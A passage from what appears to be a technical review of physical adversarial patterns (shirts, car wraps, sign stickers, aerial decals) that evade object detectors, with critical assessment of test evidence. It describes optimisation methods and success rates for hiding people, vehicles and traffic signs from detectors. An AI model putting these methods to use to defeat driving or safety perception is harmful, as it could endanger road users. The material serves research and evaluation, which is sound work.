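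Their alternative, AdvTexture, is a cloth pattern in which any piece should work. They first trained a generator, a network that turns random numbers into a picture. All its filters perform the same calculation at every position, so a larger block of random numbers gives a larger sheet of cloth with the same character throughout. During training, they pasted generated pieces onto people in the Inria photographs and adjusted the generator to lower the average score of the detector's boxes. The researchers then fixed the generator and searched for the best small block of random numbers to repeat across the sheet. They treated opposite edges of this block as joined, so the search also optimised pieces that cross a seam. Random pieces of the finished texture lowered AP to 36.2.

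A tailor made T-shirts, skirts and dresses from the printed polyester. Three people turned slowly in front of a camera 2 m away, and the researchers averaged the success rate over nine confidence thresholds from 0.1 to 0.9. On average, the dress succeeded in 89% of frames, the T-shirt in 77% and the skirt in 29%, against 9% for a texture of random colours. Success was close to 100% from the front and back and lower from the side, where less cloth is visible. The T-shirt's success rate dropped from 79% at 1.6 m to 26% at 7 m.

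Another weakness of the YOLOv3 result is that the researchers shrank the test video frames by half before running the detector, which a wearer cannot do to footage from someone else's camera. They did this because YOLOv3 has separate outputs for people of different sizes in the image. The optimisation had probably affected mainly the output that handled most of the people in the training photographs, and the people in the test videos were a different size.

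Their success rate also counted a person as hidden if no box overlapped them by more than half. In *Physically Realizable Natural-Looking Clothing Textures Evade Person Detectors via 3D Modeling*, Hu, Chu and colleagues (2023) tested AdvTexture digitally against Faster R-CNN. It succeeded in 99.98% of cases at that threshold, but in 21.73% when an overlap of a tenth was enough to count as detection. The detector had often found the wearer but drawn a box that was much too large.

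Their own pattern, AdvCaT, kept its success above 99% at both thresholds. It imitates camouflage cloth, which people wear every day, and uses 3D models of a person in a T-shirt and trousers. Each colour has a set of control points scattered over the cloth, and a pixel is likely to take the colour of a nearby point:

$$p_k = \frac{w_k}{\sum_i w_i}, \qquad w_i = \sum_j \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x-b_{ij}\rVert}{\alpha}\right)$$

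Here x is the pixel, b_ij is the j-th control point of colour i, and α sets how soft the boundaries are. If a pixel lies 1 unit from the only green point and 2 units from the only brown one, then with α = 1 the weights are 0.37 and 0.14, so the pixel has a 73% chance of being green. With α = 0.1, it is almost certain to be green. The soft rule lets the program move the points step by step to lower the detector's score. Giving each pixel the colour of the nearest point would leave the program without a usable slope, because a tiny movement of a point usually changes no pixel.

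A shirt's cutting pattern lays out the front and back as separate pieces, so points that touch on the body can be far apart on the sheet. Simulating folds by warping this sheet directly would put pieces of the back on the sleeves. The researchers therefore warped a second map, in which neighbouring points on the body remain neighbours, and kept the cutting pattern for printing. In filmed tests against Faster R-CNN, clothes designed with these simulated folds evaded detection in 85.9% of cases, compared with 19.3% for clothes designed without them and none for random camouflage. The success rate stayed above 61.5% when the wearer was within 4 m.

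*AdvTiles* (Wang, Long and colleagues, 2026) builds camouflage from 76 small tiles. The program adjusts the shapes inside each tile and chooses which tile goes where, penalising edges that do not match. It simulates a wearer with 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents an object as a cloud of soft coloured ellipsoids and calculates how each colour affects the final image. It places this figure in street scenes in sun and rain, at dusk and at night.

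They also tested older patterns on YOLOv5 in the same simulated scenes, both in their original form and repeated over the whole outfit. The table gives the percentage of people the detector missed.

| Pattern | Original form | Repeated over the outfit |
|---|---|---|
| Patch of Thys and colleagues | 12.6 | 62.1 |
| T-SEA | 41.2 | 94.6 |
| AdvTexture | 39.1 | 96.9 |
| AdvReal, a 2026 patch method | 72.5 | 97.2 |
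| AdvCaT | 73.6 | – |
| AdvTiles | 97.5 | – |
| Random camouflage | 12.8 | – |

A single patch from 2019 did no better than random camouflage. Three older patterns nearly matched AdvTiles once they covered the whole outfit, so coverage accounts for much of the gain. The main advantage of AdvTiles is that they look like ordinary camouflage. Their success rate fell from 95.9% at 3 m to 60.8% at 9 m, while that of random camouflage rose from 16.8% to 32.2% because distant people are harder to detect anyway. The margin shrank from 79 points to 29. On printed clothes, Wang and colleagues report success above 90% at most angles of a full turn.

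### Vehicles in simulated light

A car is easier to model than a shirt because it does not fold, but its paint reflects the surroundings. Most earlier vehicle camouflage came from driving simulators with simplified lighting. *R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) instead rebuilds the vehicle from photographs by Gaussian splatting.

In standard Gaussian splatting, an ellipsoid's colour can vary with viewing direction and includes the lighting in the photographs. An attack on such a model can produce one pattern for a camera in front and another for a camera behind, which no paint can reproduce. Lou and colleagues separate the surface colour from the lighting and from properties such as roughness, and optimise only the surface colour. They can then render the same paint under different skies, while an image-generating model adjusts the background to match.

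They also changed the average in expectation over transformation, since a pattern with a good average may still fail completely at certain angles or in certain light. Their program samples difficult conditions more often, which is equivalent to minimising

$$J = \tau\log\sum_i \exp\left(\frac{L_i}{\tau}\right)$$

where L_i is the loss under condition i and τ controls how strongly the worst cases dominate. Take three conditions with losses of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, and τ = 1. An ordinary average gives each a third of the weight. The formula gives the difficult one 53% and the others about 24% each.

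In simulated tests over six kinds of weather and distances of 5 to 20 m, camouflage computed on YOLOv3 lowered that detector's AP from 52.5 to 2.3. Average AP over YOLOv3 and five detectors not used to compute the camouflage fell from 61.3 to 6.8. Separating colour from light contributed the most, and without it the average fell only to 12.6.

The physical test used stickers on a 1:24 model of an Audi Q5, photographed from 20 to 50 cm away, which corresponds to roughly 5 to 12 m for a real car. AP on YOLOv3 fell from 91.3 to 28.4. The attack worked best in normal light (AP 18.5) and worst in low light (36.4). The detector still found the model car fairly often, even though the attackers had full access to it. The test also left out dirt, motion and the curved reflections of full-size bodywork.

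### Patterns that look ordinary

An attacker can make a pattern less conspicuous by using camouflage or by having an image generator draw the patch as a recognisable picture. The earlier version of the generator method uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to produce pictures that a second network cannot tell from real ones. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* describes how the attacker keeps the trained generator fixed and searches for input numbers that produce a natural-looking picture, such as a dog, that also fools the detector.

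*Diffusion to Confusion* (Lin, Chu and colleagues, 2023) replaces the GAN with a diffusion model, which makes pictures by removing noise in steps. The model first draws a picture from a text description. In each round, the program adds noise to the picture, about halfway to pure noise, and the model removes it in three steps, guided by the same text. The program then pastes the result onto photographs of people, runs the detector on them and calculates the loss, which is the highest product of objectness and person score, plus total variation. The gradient runs back through the noise removal to the picture. The text keeps the picture on its subject, and without it the patch easily loses its natural look.

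The restriction should weaken the attack, because the program can choose only among pictures that the generator would draw. Lin and colleagues claim only "acceptable attack performance". *Natural Adversarial Patch Generation Method Based on Latent Diffusion Model* (2023) calls its results competitive with similar methods, meaning other natural-looking patches. How much the attack weakens varies between tests. When Hu, Chu and colleagues repeated patches over clothes and tested them on Faster R-CNN, the GAN patch succeeded in 43.7% of cases and the patch of Thys and colleagues in 72.3%. When Wang and colleagues tested patches on YOLOv5, the GAN patch reached 66.7%, the Thys patch 62.1%, and T-SEA, which does not have to look natural, 94.6%.

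Hu, Chu and colleagues separately measured how natural the clothing looks by showing pictures of eight T-shirts to 93 people, who rated them from 1 (not natural at all) to 7. AdvCaT scored 4.89, significantly higher than five other adversarial patterns, while the two ordinary shirts scored 6.08 and 5.05. Giving the program more freedom over the colours raised AdvCaT's success but made it look less like camouflage. A dog's head on the front of a shirt may pass as a print, but the same head repeated all over it looks odd, so it is harder to make a shirt look ordinary when the pattern covers all of it. Making patches look natural is still an unsolved problem. Yan and colleagues list their patch's appearance as a limitation and suggest disguising it as a common pattern.

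### Computing a pattern on several detectors

An attacker who does not know which detector is in use can optimize a pattern against several at once and hope that it exploits a weakness they share. *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, by Wu and colleagues, used this approach. According to *Physical Adversarial Attacks for Surveillance* (2023), their program lowered the person score in YOLO, a single-pass detector, and the general objectness score in Faster R-CNN, a two-stage detector.

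Adding up the losses can favour the detector that is easier to fool. Xu and colleagues therefore made the weights part of the problem:

$$\min_{\delta}\ \max_{w}\ \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(\delta) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\left\lVert w-\frac{1}{N}\right\rVert^2 + \lambda g(\delta)$$

Here δ is the pattern, φ_i is its loss on detector i, and g measures roughness. The weights w add up to 1. The inner step shifts weight to the detector that the pattern fools least, and the γ term keeps the weights from moving too far from equal. In digital tests, equal weights gave 60% success on YOLOv2 and 32% on Faster R-CNN, while the adjusted weights gave 53% and 47%. Patterns computed for a single detector had higher success on that detector (74% for YOLOv2 and 61% for Faster R-CNN), but only 10% to 13% on the other. The joint pattern avoids this drop, but only for two detectors that the attacker already has.

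In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) optimise their patch, AdvAD, on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. They cut random holes in it during training so that it does not depend on one small area. They also reduce the weight of the detector with the largest loss fastest, so that it does not dominate. Removing this adjustment changed their results by less than half a point.

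SSD, an older single-pass design, was the only detector in the main test that AdvAD had not used in training. On COCO photographs, SSD's mean AP over all classes was 56.9 with a plain grey patch, 37.5 with the method of Thys and colleagues trained on YOLOv5 alone, and 32.1 with AdvAD. Training on a second detector thus lowered AP by about five more points. When Zhu and colleagues trained on YOLOv5 and SSD and tested on Faster R-CNN, AP was 33.9, no better than the older method's 33.6. They also printed the patch and photographed it on vehicles and people, but they show only the pictures and give no success rates.

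### Searching with scores alone

If a system returns its boxes and scores, the attacker can test patches on it directly. *Budget-Aware Adaptive Adversarial Patches for Black-Box Object Detection* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2026) presents PatchBandit, a program that searches for patches this way, using one image and the detector's scores for it. In each round, it picks a position on a grid, favouring kinds of position that have worked before but still trying others. It makes several randomly altered copies of the patch, runs the detector on each, and changes the patch to be more like the copies that lowered the score most. If progress stalls, it enlarges the patch.

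The attack succeeds if the score of the initially top-scoring object class drops by at least 0.25 and ends at 0.10 or less. PatchBandit succeeded on 77.5% of images with YOLOv5, 89.7% with Faster R-CNN and 59.1% with YOLOS, a transformer-based detector. The typical patch covered 8.3% of the image for YOLOv5 and 0.9% for Faster R-CNN. The Faster R-CNN result is difficult to interpret because the same table lists a score drop of only 0.075. The search for good positions may matter less than its designers suggest, since a version without position information did slightly better on YOLOv5, at 78.9%.

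The paper gives the median number of queries for YOLOv5 as 49 in one place and 1,079 in another. The corresponding figures for Faster R-CNN also differ by a factor of about 22, so the smaller numbers may count rounds of about 22 queries. At 1,079 queries, the method needs about 1% of the roughly 110,000 that MohajerAnsari and colleagues attribute to *Patch of Invisibility*, which computes one reusable patch rather than a new one for each image.

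This success measure is also looser than hiding, because it counts a bicycle relabelled as a motorbike even though the detector still reports an object. In the physical trial, a printed patch on a bottle produced the labels "chair" and "tvmonitor" in two conditions. On two other bottles, the detector still reported a bottle, with a misplaced box and scores of 0.41 and 0.81. Four conditions with one patch can show that an effect survives printing, but they are too few to give a success rate. Passers-by cannot see a street camera's scores, so the method suits an attacker who can buy the same product or use it online.

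### What transfer results imply for secret detectors

An attacker who can neither inspect nor query a detector has to compute the pattern on a different detector and rely on it transferring. Hu, Huang and colleagues tested such transfer with real clothes, using 192 video frames for each combination. The table shows the success rate in per cent, averaged over the nine thresholds, for T-shirts with patterns computed on the detector in the left column.

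| Computed on | YOLOv2 | YOLOv3 | Faster R-CNN | Mask R-CNN | RetinaNet | Cascade Mask R-CNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 74.3 | 52.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 18.2 | 0.0 |
| YOLOv3 | 51.8 | 70.1 | 1.4 | 3.7 | 45.3 | 0.9 |
| Faster R-CNN | 61.7 | 23.7 | 93.0 | 84.8 | 90.0 | 69.5 |
| Mask R-CNN | 54.7 | 35.9 | 87.3 | 85.5 | 83.8 | 57.5 |

Patterns transfer well between related designs, such as Faster R-CNN and Mask R-CNN, but transfer can work in only one direction. The shirt computed on Faster R-CNN hid people from YOLOv2 in most frames, but the YOLOv2 shirt had no effect on Faster R-CNN. AdvCaT computed on Faster R-CNN succeeded in 92.2% of digital tests on Mask R-CNN, 65.1% on a transformer-based detector and 23.3% on YOLOv3. AdvTiles computed on YOLOv8 reached 97.2% on FCOS, another single-pass detector, but 63.2% on YOLO26. A high success rate on one detector is therefore a poor predictor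 of the rate on another, even between versions of the same family.

All of these detectors are public, and so are the eleven that *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* covers with its 94 patches. Many were also trained on the same COCO photographs. If transfer depends partly on shared training data, as the results of Ilyas and colleagues suggest, then patches could transfer less well to a vendor's detector trained on private footage. The vehicle camouflage of Lou and colleagues offers some support for this. It nearly eliminated detections by most of the conventional detectors, all trained on COCO, but it lowered AP only from 89.9 to 74.2 for DINO and from 93.9 to 67.5 for GLIP, both larger models. Those two models differ from the others in design as well as training data, so the comparison cannot separate the two causes.

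Keeping a detector secret doesn't reliably protect the vendor either, since the shirt computed on Faster R-CNN worked on four of the five other detectors in more than 60% of frames. But the vendor can test its product against published patterns, while a person wearing one in front of an unknown camera can't tell whether it worked.

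## How well printed patterns work outside the laboratory

A wearer who cannot see a detector's output has to rely on other people's tests, most of which used stored images. On a street, the detector processes the pattern only after the printer, the light, the camera's lens and sensor, and usually video compression have each shifted its colours or removed detail. The programs that compute patterns simulate these changes only roughly.

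### What degrades a pattern

Schack, Petrovic and Saukh (2024), in *Breaking the Illusion*, varied several of these conditions one at a time. They arranged a bottle, a cup, a potted plant, a tennis racket, a spoon and a picture of a person in front of a webcam, then added a patch printed on ordinary printer paper. This type of patch suppresses detections across the picture without touching the objects. They also made matching changes to digital images and ran YOLOv3 on both versions. They measured average precision (AP) over all object classes, so a lower AP means a more effective patch.

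Lighting strongly affected whether the printed patch worked. The researchers fixed the camera's exposure time so that bright light would overexpose the picture. Once the brightest areas lost their detail, the patch stopped working and AP returned to its unpatched level. In the digital images, the patch worked equally well at every brightness. The printed patch also failed under blue to violet light from a coloured lamp, although the detector still found the objects in the unpatched scene as well as before. To copy one such scene digitally, the researchers trained a small network to find the best-matching colour changes. AP was 0.14 in the digital copy and 0.40 in the real scene, a gap they put at about 64%. Attackers cannot control street lighting, though they can allow for a printer's limited colours in advance.

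Angle had a more predictable effect. The patch still worked when tilted up to about 40 degrees away from the camera, but stopped working when rotated more than 20 degrees in the plane of the picture. Angle affected printed and digital patches similarly, though the digital one was stronger throughout.

A printed pattern covers fewer pixels the farther it is from the camera. If a camera has a 90-degree field of view and takes pictures 1,920 pixels wide, the picture spans 10 m at a distance of 5 m, so a patch 40 cm wide covers about 77 pixels. At 20 m it covers 19. Many detectors first shrink the picture to 640 pixels across, which leaves 26 pixels at 5 m and 6 at 20 m. At 6 pixels, a pattern that was 250 pixels wide in the file has lost nearly all its detail and is narrower than one cell of YOLO26's finest grid, which is 8 pixels wide. The problem is worse in pictures from aircraft, where whole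 vehicles may cover few pixels.

Movement blurs the remaining detail. A person walking at 1.4 m per second moves almost 5 cm during a 1/30-second exposure. At 5 m from the same camera, that smears the pattern over about 9 pixels of the original picture. Schack and colleagues simulated blur digitally by filtering out fine detail, and the patch had no effect when the picture kept less than a certain amount. Reducing the number of colours weakened the patch much less.

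They did not vary video compression. Common video formats store colour at a lower resolution than brightness and discard fine detail, so compression probably acts like additional blur, with the amount depending on the camera's settings. They also did not test partial covering, which happens when a bag strap, a folded arm or another pedestrian hides part of a shirt. The closest evidence is the drop in success that Xu and colleagues found when the wearer sat down. Partial covering should affect repeating patterns less.

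Schack and colleagues tested one indoor scene with no moving people, and they placed the patch beside the objects instead of on them, so their figures are weak evidence of how often a shirt would work. The experiment does show that a digital simulation can get the direction of an effect wrong as well as its size, since a change in brightness that disabled the printed patch did not affect the digital one.

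### Many patterns in the same scenes

Published patterns are hard to compare because research groups film in different weather and at different distances, and test different detectors. Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) avoided this in *PADetBench* by running the comparison in CARLA, a driving simulator. They collected 23 published attacks and 48 detectors, and placed each pattern on the same virtual people or vehicles. For each pattern they generated 7,200 images, combining ten kinds of weather with different places, distances and camera angles.

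Patterns on vehicles lowered the detectors' average recall by up to 50%, while patterns on people lowered it by less than 20%. The attack success rate, the share of the original recall that an attack removed, was above 70% for ACTIVE, the strongest vehicle pattern, and below 20% for most patterns for people. Lian and colleagues attribute the difference to the stronger vehicle attacks' use of three-dimensional models, since most patterns for people start as flat patches. The best pattern for people was AdvTexture, the repeating cloth pattern, which fits that explanation.

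EfficientNet, RTMDet and the YOLO versions up to YOLOv8 resisted most of the attacks, but across all 48 detectors, those more accurate on ordinary pictures were not reliably more resistant. Lian and colleagues also found that the patterns performed worse than in the papers that introduced them, and suggest that newer detectors and harsher conditions may both contribute.

The attackers had not used most of the 48 detectors to compute their patterns, so a weak result may come from poor transfer between detectors, from the viewing conditions or from both. The simulator also applies each pattern directly to the surface, without printing it or putting it on cloth, so real results could be even weaker.

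### Tests on commercial cars

Few researchers have tested attacks on detectors inside products. Commercial cars are an exception, because anyone can rent one and check its dashboard to see whether it has recognised a traffic sign. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that altered speed-limit signs consistently fooled the recognition system of a commercial car in real driving. It remained unclear whether such signs would also fool other cars.

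Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four popular cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, which they presented at the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium in 2025. They rebuilt three published sticker attacks that hide a sign from a detector (RP2, SIB and FTE) and computed each one separately on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN. They used stop signs, which two of the cars could recognise, and 25 mph signs, which three could recognise, giving 30 combinations of attack, source detector, car and sign. For each combination, they drove the car towards the sign three times at 5 mph, on a rooftop car park in afternoon sun.

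Every car recognised the clean signs every time. With the stickers, 28 of the 30 combinations never worked, and the other two worked in all three runs, both on the stop sign with the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original papers tested transfer to other detectors. FTE had the best transfer result in its own paper, at 89.8%, including a test on a commercial car, but it did not fool any of the four cars here.

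Wang, Xie and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but that figure counts every car from five brands, although they tested one model from each of four. Three runs per combination are also too few to distinguish an attack that never works from one that works occasionally.

The cars' memory may explain part of the gap. The researchers showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid the sign for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still displayed the result. Once they had detected a sign, they stored it until they had passed its position. A hiding attack therefore has to succeed at every moment when the car could register the sign, and the researchers turned this into a formula:

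$$\text{SysHA} = \prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(f_i\right)^{\frac{d}{nvt}}$$

SysHA is the estimated chance that the car misses the sign on the whole approach. The approach has length d and is divided into n equal stretches, and f_i is the share of frames in stretch i in which the attack hides the sign. The car drives at speed v and needs time t to store a sign, so the exponent is the number of chances it has to store the sign within one stretch.

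On the detector it was designed for, RP2 hid the sign in 41.8%, 10.0%, 23.8%, 65.4%, 99.9% and 100% of frames, from the nearest five-metre stretch to the farthest. The average is 56.8%, but if the car has one chance to store the sign per stretch, the exponent is 1 and the product is about 0.7%. Wang, Xie and colleagues averaged over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and storage times of up to a second and got 6.6%. The table shows their results in per cent, with the transfer figures averaged over six detectors.

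| Attack | Frames hidden, own detector | Whole approach, own detector | Frames hidden, transfer | Whole approach, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 56.8 | 6.6 | 42.6 | 14.5 |
| SIB | 87.1 | 45.1 | 38.9 | 12.4 |
| FTE | 47.5 | 5.2 | 35.7 | 11.0 |

When a system remembers what it detects, an attacker who wants to create a false sign needs to succeed only once. The version of SIB made for this purpose had an estimated success rate over the whole approach of 87.6% on the detector it was designed against and 64.2% on others. In Na and colleagues' shop-shelf tests, hiding objects was easier than creating false ones, but the reverse can be true for a system with memory.

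### From one frame to a whole passage

Suppose a pattern hides its wearer in 90% of frames, and the software processes 30 frames as the wearer walks past a camera. If each frame were independent, the chance of staying hidden in all of them would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. To stay hidden for the whole walk half the time, the wearer would need a pattern that works in 97.7% of frames. At 57%, the rate that Xu and colleagues measured for their worn shirt on YOLOv2, the chance would be about one in 21 million.

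Frames are not independent, however, because two pictures taken a thirtieth of a second apart are nearly identical and the detector will usually give the same result for both. If the 30 frames amount to only three distinct situations, such as approaching, passing and leaving, the chance of staying hidden rises to 0.9³, or 73%. If all 30 frames always had the same outcome, the chance would be 90%.

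Correlation does not always help the wearer, because the effect depends on how the failures are distributed across passages. One pattern might work perfectly on nine passages out of ten and fail completely on the tenth, when the light is different. Another might fail on every passage, but only in the three frames of 30 in which the wearer turns sideways. Both hide the wearer in 90% of frames, but the first succeeds on 90% of passages and the second on none. The usual test averages the success rate over frames from several distances and angles, so it does not distinguish between them.

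The operator's alarm rule matters as much as the pattern. The table gives the chance that the wearer triggers no alarm, assuming 30 independent frames with a 10% chance of detection in each.

| The system acts on | Chance of triggering nothing |
|---|---|
| One detection | 4% |
| Three detections anywhere in the 30 frames | 41% |
| Five detections anywhere in the 30 frames | 82% |
| Three detections in a row | 97% |

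A rule that requires several detections cuts false alarms but also makes a mediocre pattern much more useful. The last row is the least realistic because detections in real footage come in clusters, so three consecutive detections are more common than they would be if frames were independent. The first row covers a system that stores every vehicle or person it finds. A loitering alarm depends on following someone over time, and a tracker may need few detections to do that. Wang, Xie and colleagues put the time that ordinary trackers retain an object at up to about three seconds, so one detection every few seconds could maintain a track.

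Researchers could measure the passage rate directly by filming many people walking a fixed route, with and without the pattern, and counting the walks on which the system raised its alarm. The studies of worn patterns described so far mostly report rates per frame.

### Who wore the patterns

Albert, Delano and colleagues (2020), in *Ethical Testing in the Real World*, reviewed seven papers on patterns, caps and glasses meant to defeat person detection or face recognition. The seven are not a random sample, because they were chosen for having physical tests on people, with particular attention to papers that had wide press coverage. Six papers had between one and ten testers, and the number is unknown for the 2019 patch paper by Thys and colleagues. Two papers, including the "invisibility cloak" paper by Wu and colleagues, had only one tester. Only the study of printed glasses by Sharif and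 colleagues gave its testers' age, gender and race, and four papers gave none of these.

The testers were often the researchers or their friends and colleagues. As a result, Albert and colleagues point out, nobody can tell whether body shape, height, skin colour or the way a garment hangs affects the results. None of the papers described how the researchers obtained consent, and only one discussed possible harm to testers.

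Tests on a few people support only weak conclusions, even when every test succeeds. If a shirt works on all three people in a random sample, its failure rate among people in general could still be as high as 63% (at the usual 95% confidence level). With ten out of ten, it could be as high as 26%. Friends of the researchers are not a random sample, so testing on them leaves more uncertainty. Filming the same three people for thousands of frames does not reduce the uncertainty, because it adds no new people.

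Albert and colleagues also criticize the claims researchers made. Thys and colleagues wrote that security systems using similar detectors might be vulnerable, based on a physical test for which they reported no numbers or controls. Wu and colleagues described their physical tests better but, according to the critique, made public claims that went further than those tests. These claims matter because advocates had approached several of the critique's authors about using such techniques in high-risk situations. Albert and colleagues recommend that researchers include the people surveillance affects most and vary height, weight, mobility and camera angle, and that papers be required to state their limits in the introduction and conclusion.

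Their review is six years old, and testing has since become more systematic in some respects. Hu, Huang and colleagues filmed wearers through a full turn, which is an improvement on a demonstration video, but they used only three people. Face recognition research has a similar gap. Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026) tested disguises on live systems in *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition* and concluded that attacks on digital images work well but do not capture the complexity of live face recognition.

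### The noRecognition car wrap

Bill Swearingen, an American cybersecurity executive, runs noRecognition, the most prominent recent project of this kind. He claims he can produce patterns on demand that stop some of the most common plate readers and surveillance cameras from detecting whatever the pattern covers (Cybercrime Magazine, 2026, citing TechCrunch). In June 2026, Startland News' *No Recognition* (2026) still described testing printed fabric on physical cameras as a goal.

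The first public test took place on 7 August 2026 at Def Con, a hacker conference in Las Vegas. According to TechSpot, Swearingen and the car-video producer Donut Media covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with a pattern and drove it past a camera made by Flock, which supplies plate readers to American police. "We proved it was effective," Swearingen told TechCrunch. Assodigitale's *A Def Con un pattern inganna le telecamere Flock* reports that, according to the project, the car produced no alert, although the system kept the video.

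This is thin evidence. Centrum.cz's *Vzor vytištěný na fólii ošálí AI v dopravních kamerách* notes that it was one test on one camera, without an independent audit, raw logs or a complete video. Assodigitale's account mentions no run with an unwrapped Yaris, which is the obvious control, because a missing alert means little unless the same car would otherwise have caused one. Such cameras also make mistakes without help. Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* reports that the city of Roseville, California, found its Flock cameras read plates correctly only 29% of the time. Plate reading is a different task from finding a car, but the figure shows why one missed vehicle proves little. (Whether a driver may use such a wrap on public roads is a separate legal question.)

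The project's published scores come from digital tests, according to Assodigitale, which describes 31.7 million trials on eleven targets with simulated printing and filming and full access to the models' weights. The number of trials reflects how long the program searched, not how often a finished pattern works. The most relevant score is for a detector the project extracted from an installed camera. That detector missed the pattern in 148 of 240 cases, or 61.7%. YOLOv5 missed it in 90%. No single pattern has defeated all eleven targets.

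These results are moderate compared with earlier work. The shirt made by Xu and colleagues scored 17 percentage points lower when worn than in digital tests, and a similar loss would bring the 61.7% below half of all frames. Even the 90% on YOLOv5 could correspond to almost any passage rate up to 90%. The result on the extracted detector is still the most interesting, because it comes from testing a real product's software, which most academic tests don't do.

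Swearingen keeps his strongest patterns off the project's website because camera operators could otherwise train their models on them, according to Fast Company Middle East. The secrecy may keep the patterns effective for longer, but it also prevents outsiders from checking them. The same article describes the exact size of the printed pattern as critical to whether it works. This suggests that the effect depends on distance from the camera, since moving the pattern farther away shrinks it in the picture just as printing it smaller does.

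People have bought the clothing without waiting for independent tests. The Shared Security Podcast episode *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?*, released on 31 August 2026, put the Kickstarter total at more than $130,000. Its title, which is also the title of Swearingen's talk at the Black Hat security conference, mentions only facial recognition, but the episode's notes describe person detection and face recognition as different problems.

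### Weckert's shirt and clothes on sale

Simon Weckert makes a narrower claim for his shirt, vouching for it only on YOLO. The demonstration Koebler described compared the same person with and without the shirt, but not with an ordinary shirt held the same way, so it could not separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering the torso with cloth. Koebler also held the shirt up instead of wearing it, so the test did not show how the pattern works on a moving body.

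In PetaPixel's *This Hawaiian Shirt Tricks AI Surveillance Cameras Into Thinking You’re Not Human* (2026), Weckert says that the saturated colours strongly activate the network's early layers while the overlapping shapes break up the body's outline. The explanation is plausible, but confirming it would require measuring the network's internal activity.

| Test | Who ran it | Software | Comparison | Result |
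|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stickers on traffic signs | Wang, Xie and colleagues | Four commercial cars | Clean signs, three runs each | 2 of 30 combinations worked |
| noRecognition scores | The project itself | Eleven models, digital only | Ordinary T-shirt in one published example | 61.7% missed on a detector from a real camera |
| noRecognition car wrap | Swearingen and Donut Media | One Flock camera | No published run without the wrap | No alert, according to the project |
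| Weckert's shirt | Weckert, with a reporter present | YOLO on his own camera | Same person without the shirt | Box disappeared |

There is even less evidence that other clothes on sale work. Quartz published *Anti-surveillance t-shirts don't fool security cameras* when sellers on Redbubble and Teespring were offering several "adversarial" T-shirts. Even the research shirt from Northeastern University pictured in the article was only 63% effective in physical tests. According to Assodigitale, the Manifesto Collection from the Italian label Cap_able should make software classify the wearer as a dog, a zebra or a giraffe, which is more difficult than hiding the wearer.

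### Protection or protest

The day before the Def Con test, the security technologist Bruce Schneier published *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) on his blog. He called the clothing a cool idea but worried that it was "mostly security theater", his term for measures that make people feel safer without protecting them. He did not want people to "mistakenly rely on this stuff", arguing that there is no reason to trust it without serious testing and that even a tested garment may stop working when the software changes.

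In the passage that Schneier quoted, a commentator named Bell agrees that nobody has properly tested these products and says that many surveillance systems can cope with a little resistance, but adds that fashion is "also a visible sign of resistance". Weckert similarly says he wants his shirt to teach people about surveillance and make them feel they have tools against it. A protest garment can do this even if every camera detects the wearer, and being conspicuous becomes an advantage.

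Schneier's objection still applies to anyone who buys the shirt for protection. A demonstrator who wrongly believes that the cameras cannot detect them may take risks they would otherwise avoid, and nothing on the street will reveal the mistake. Weckert accepts that software updates limit the life of his design and plans to release a new pattern for every new YOLO version, but a wearer would still have to know which version a particular camera runs.

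## Drones as watchers and drones as hidden objects

In a detection attack, a drone may carry the camera that films people and vehicles from above, or it may be the object that a camera on the ground is meant to detect. In both cases, the camera is usually farther from its target than a street camera would be, and distance removes the detail that a computed pattern depends on.

### The view from above

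Objects in aerial pictures are small. In *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, Van Etten (2022) reports that the labelled objects in VisDrone, a standard collection of drone photographs, have a median extent of 34 pixels. A patch covering a fifth of such an object's area is about 15 pixels wide.

Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, calculate how much detail is lost:

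$$\rho = \frac{Rg}{s}$$

Here R is the number of dots across the printed pattern, s is its width in metres, and g is the length of ground that one camera pixel covers. For a roof decal 2 m wide with 256 dots across, and 5.6 cm of ground per pixel, ρ is 7.17, so each pixel averages about seven dots in each direction. The whole decal is about 36 pixels wide in the image. Shrestha and colleagues blur the pattern to match during optimisation, so the result cannot depend on detail the camera will lose.

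The direction of view also matters, because a camera looking straight down sees roofs, heads and shoulders, and a patch on someone's chest is almost edge-on. *VFACamou* (2026) therefore computes clothing patterns for a drone's changing viewpoint. An aerial patch also has to work at every rotation, because vehicles can point any way in an aerial picture, whereas people in street footage are nearly always upright. A flat roof panel appears shorter as the camera moves away from directly overhead, and at 60 degrees from the vertical it appears half as long.

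Shrestha and colleagues measured these effects in simulated flights, testing a decal on a segmentation model, which labels every pixel of a picture instead of drawing boxes. They counted only vehicles that the model recognised without the decal. The attack succeeded on 28.9% of these when the camera was within 10 degrees of the vertical and on none beyond 60 degrees. With the camera near the vertical, the success rate fell from 69.1% at heights of 19 to 30 m to 3.6% at 50 to 63 m. The time of day made much less difference.

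### From digital aircraft to printed car roofs

Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial patch camouflage against aerial detection*, tried to hide parked aircraft from object detectors that search aerial images. Drones collect far more footage than analysts can watch, so a detector selects what they see, and they may never see an aircraft it misses. A patch could also be much smaller than a camouflage net.

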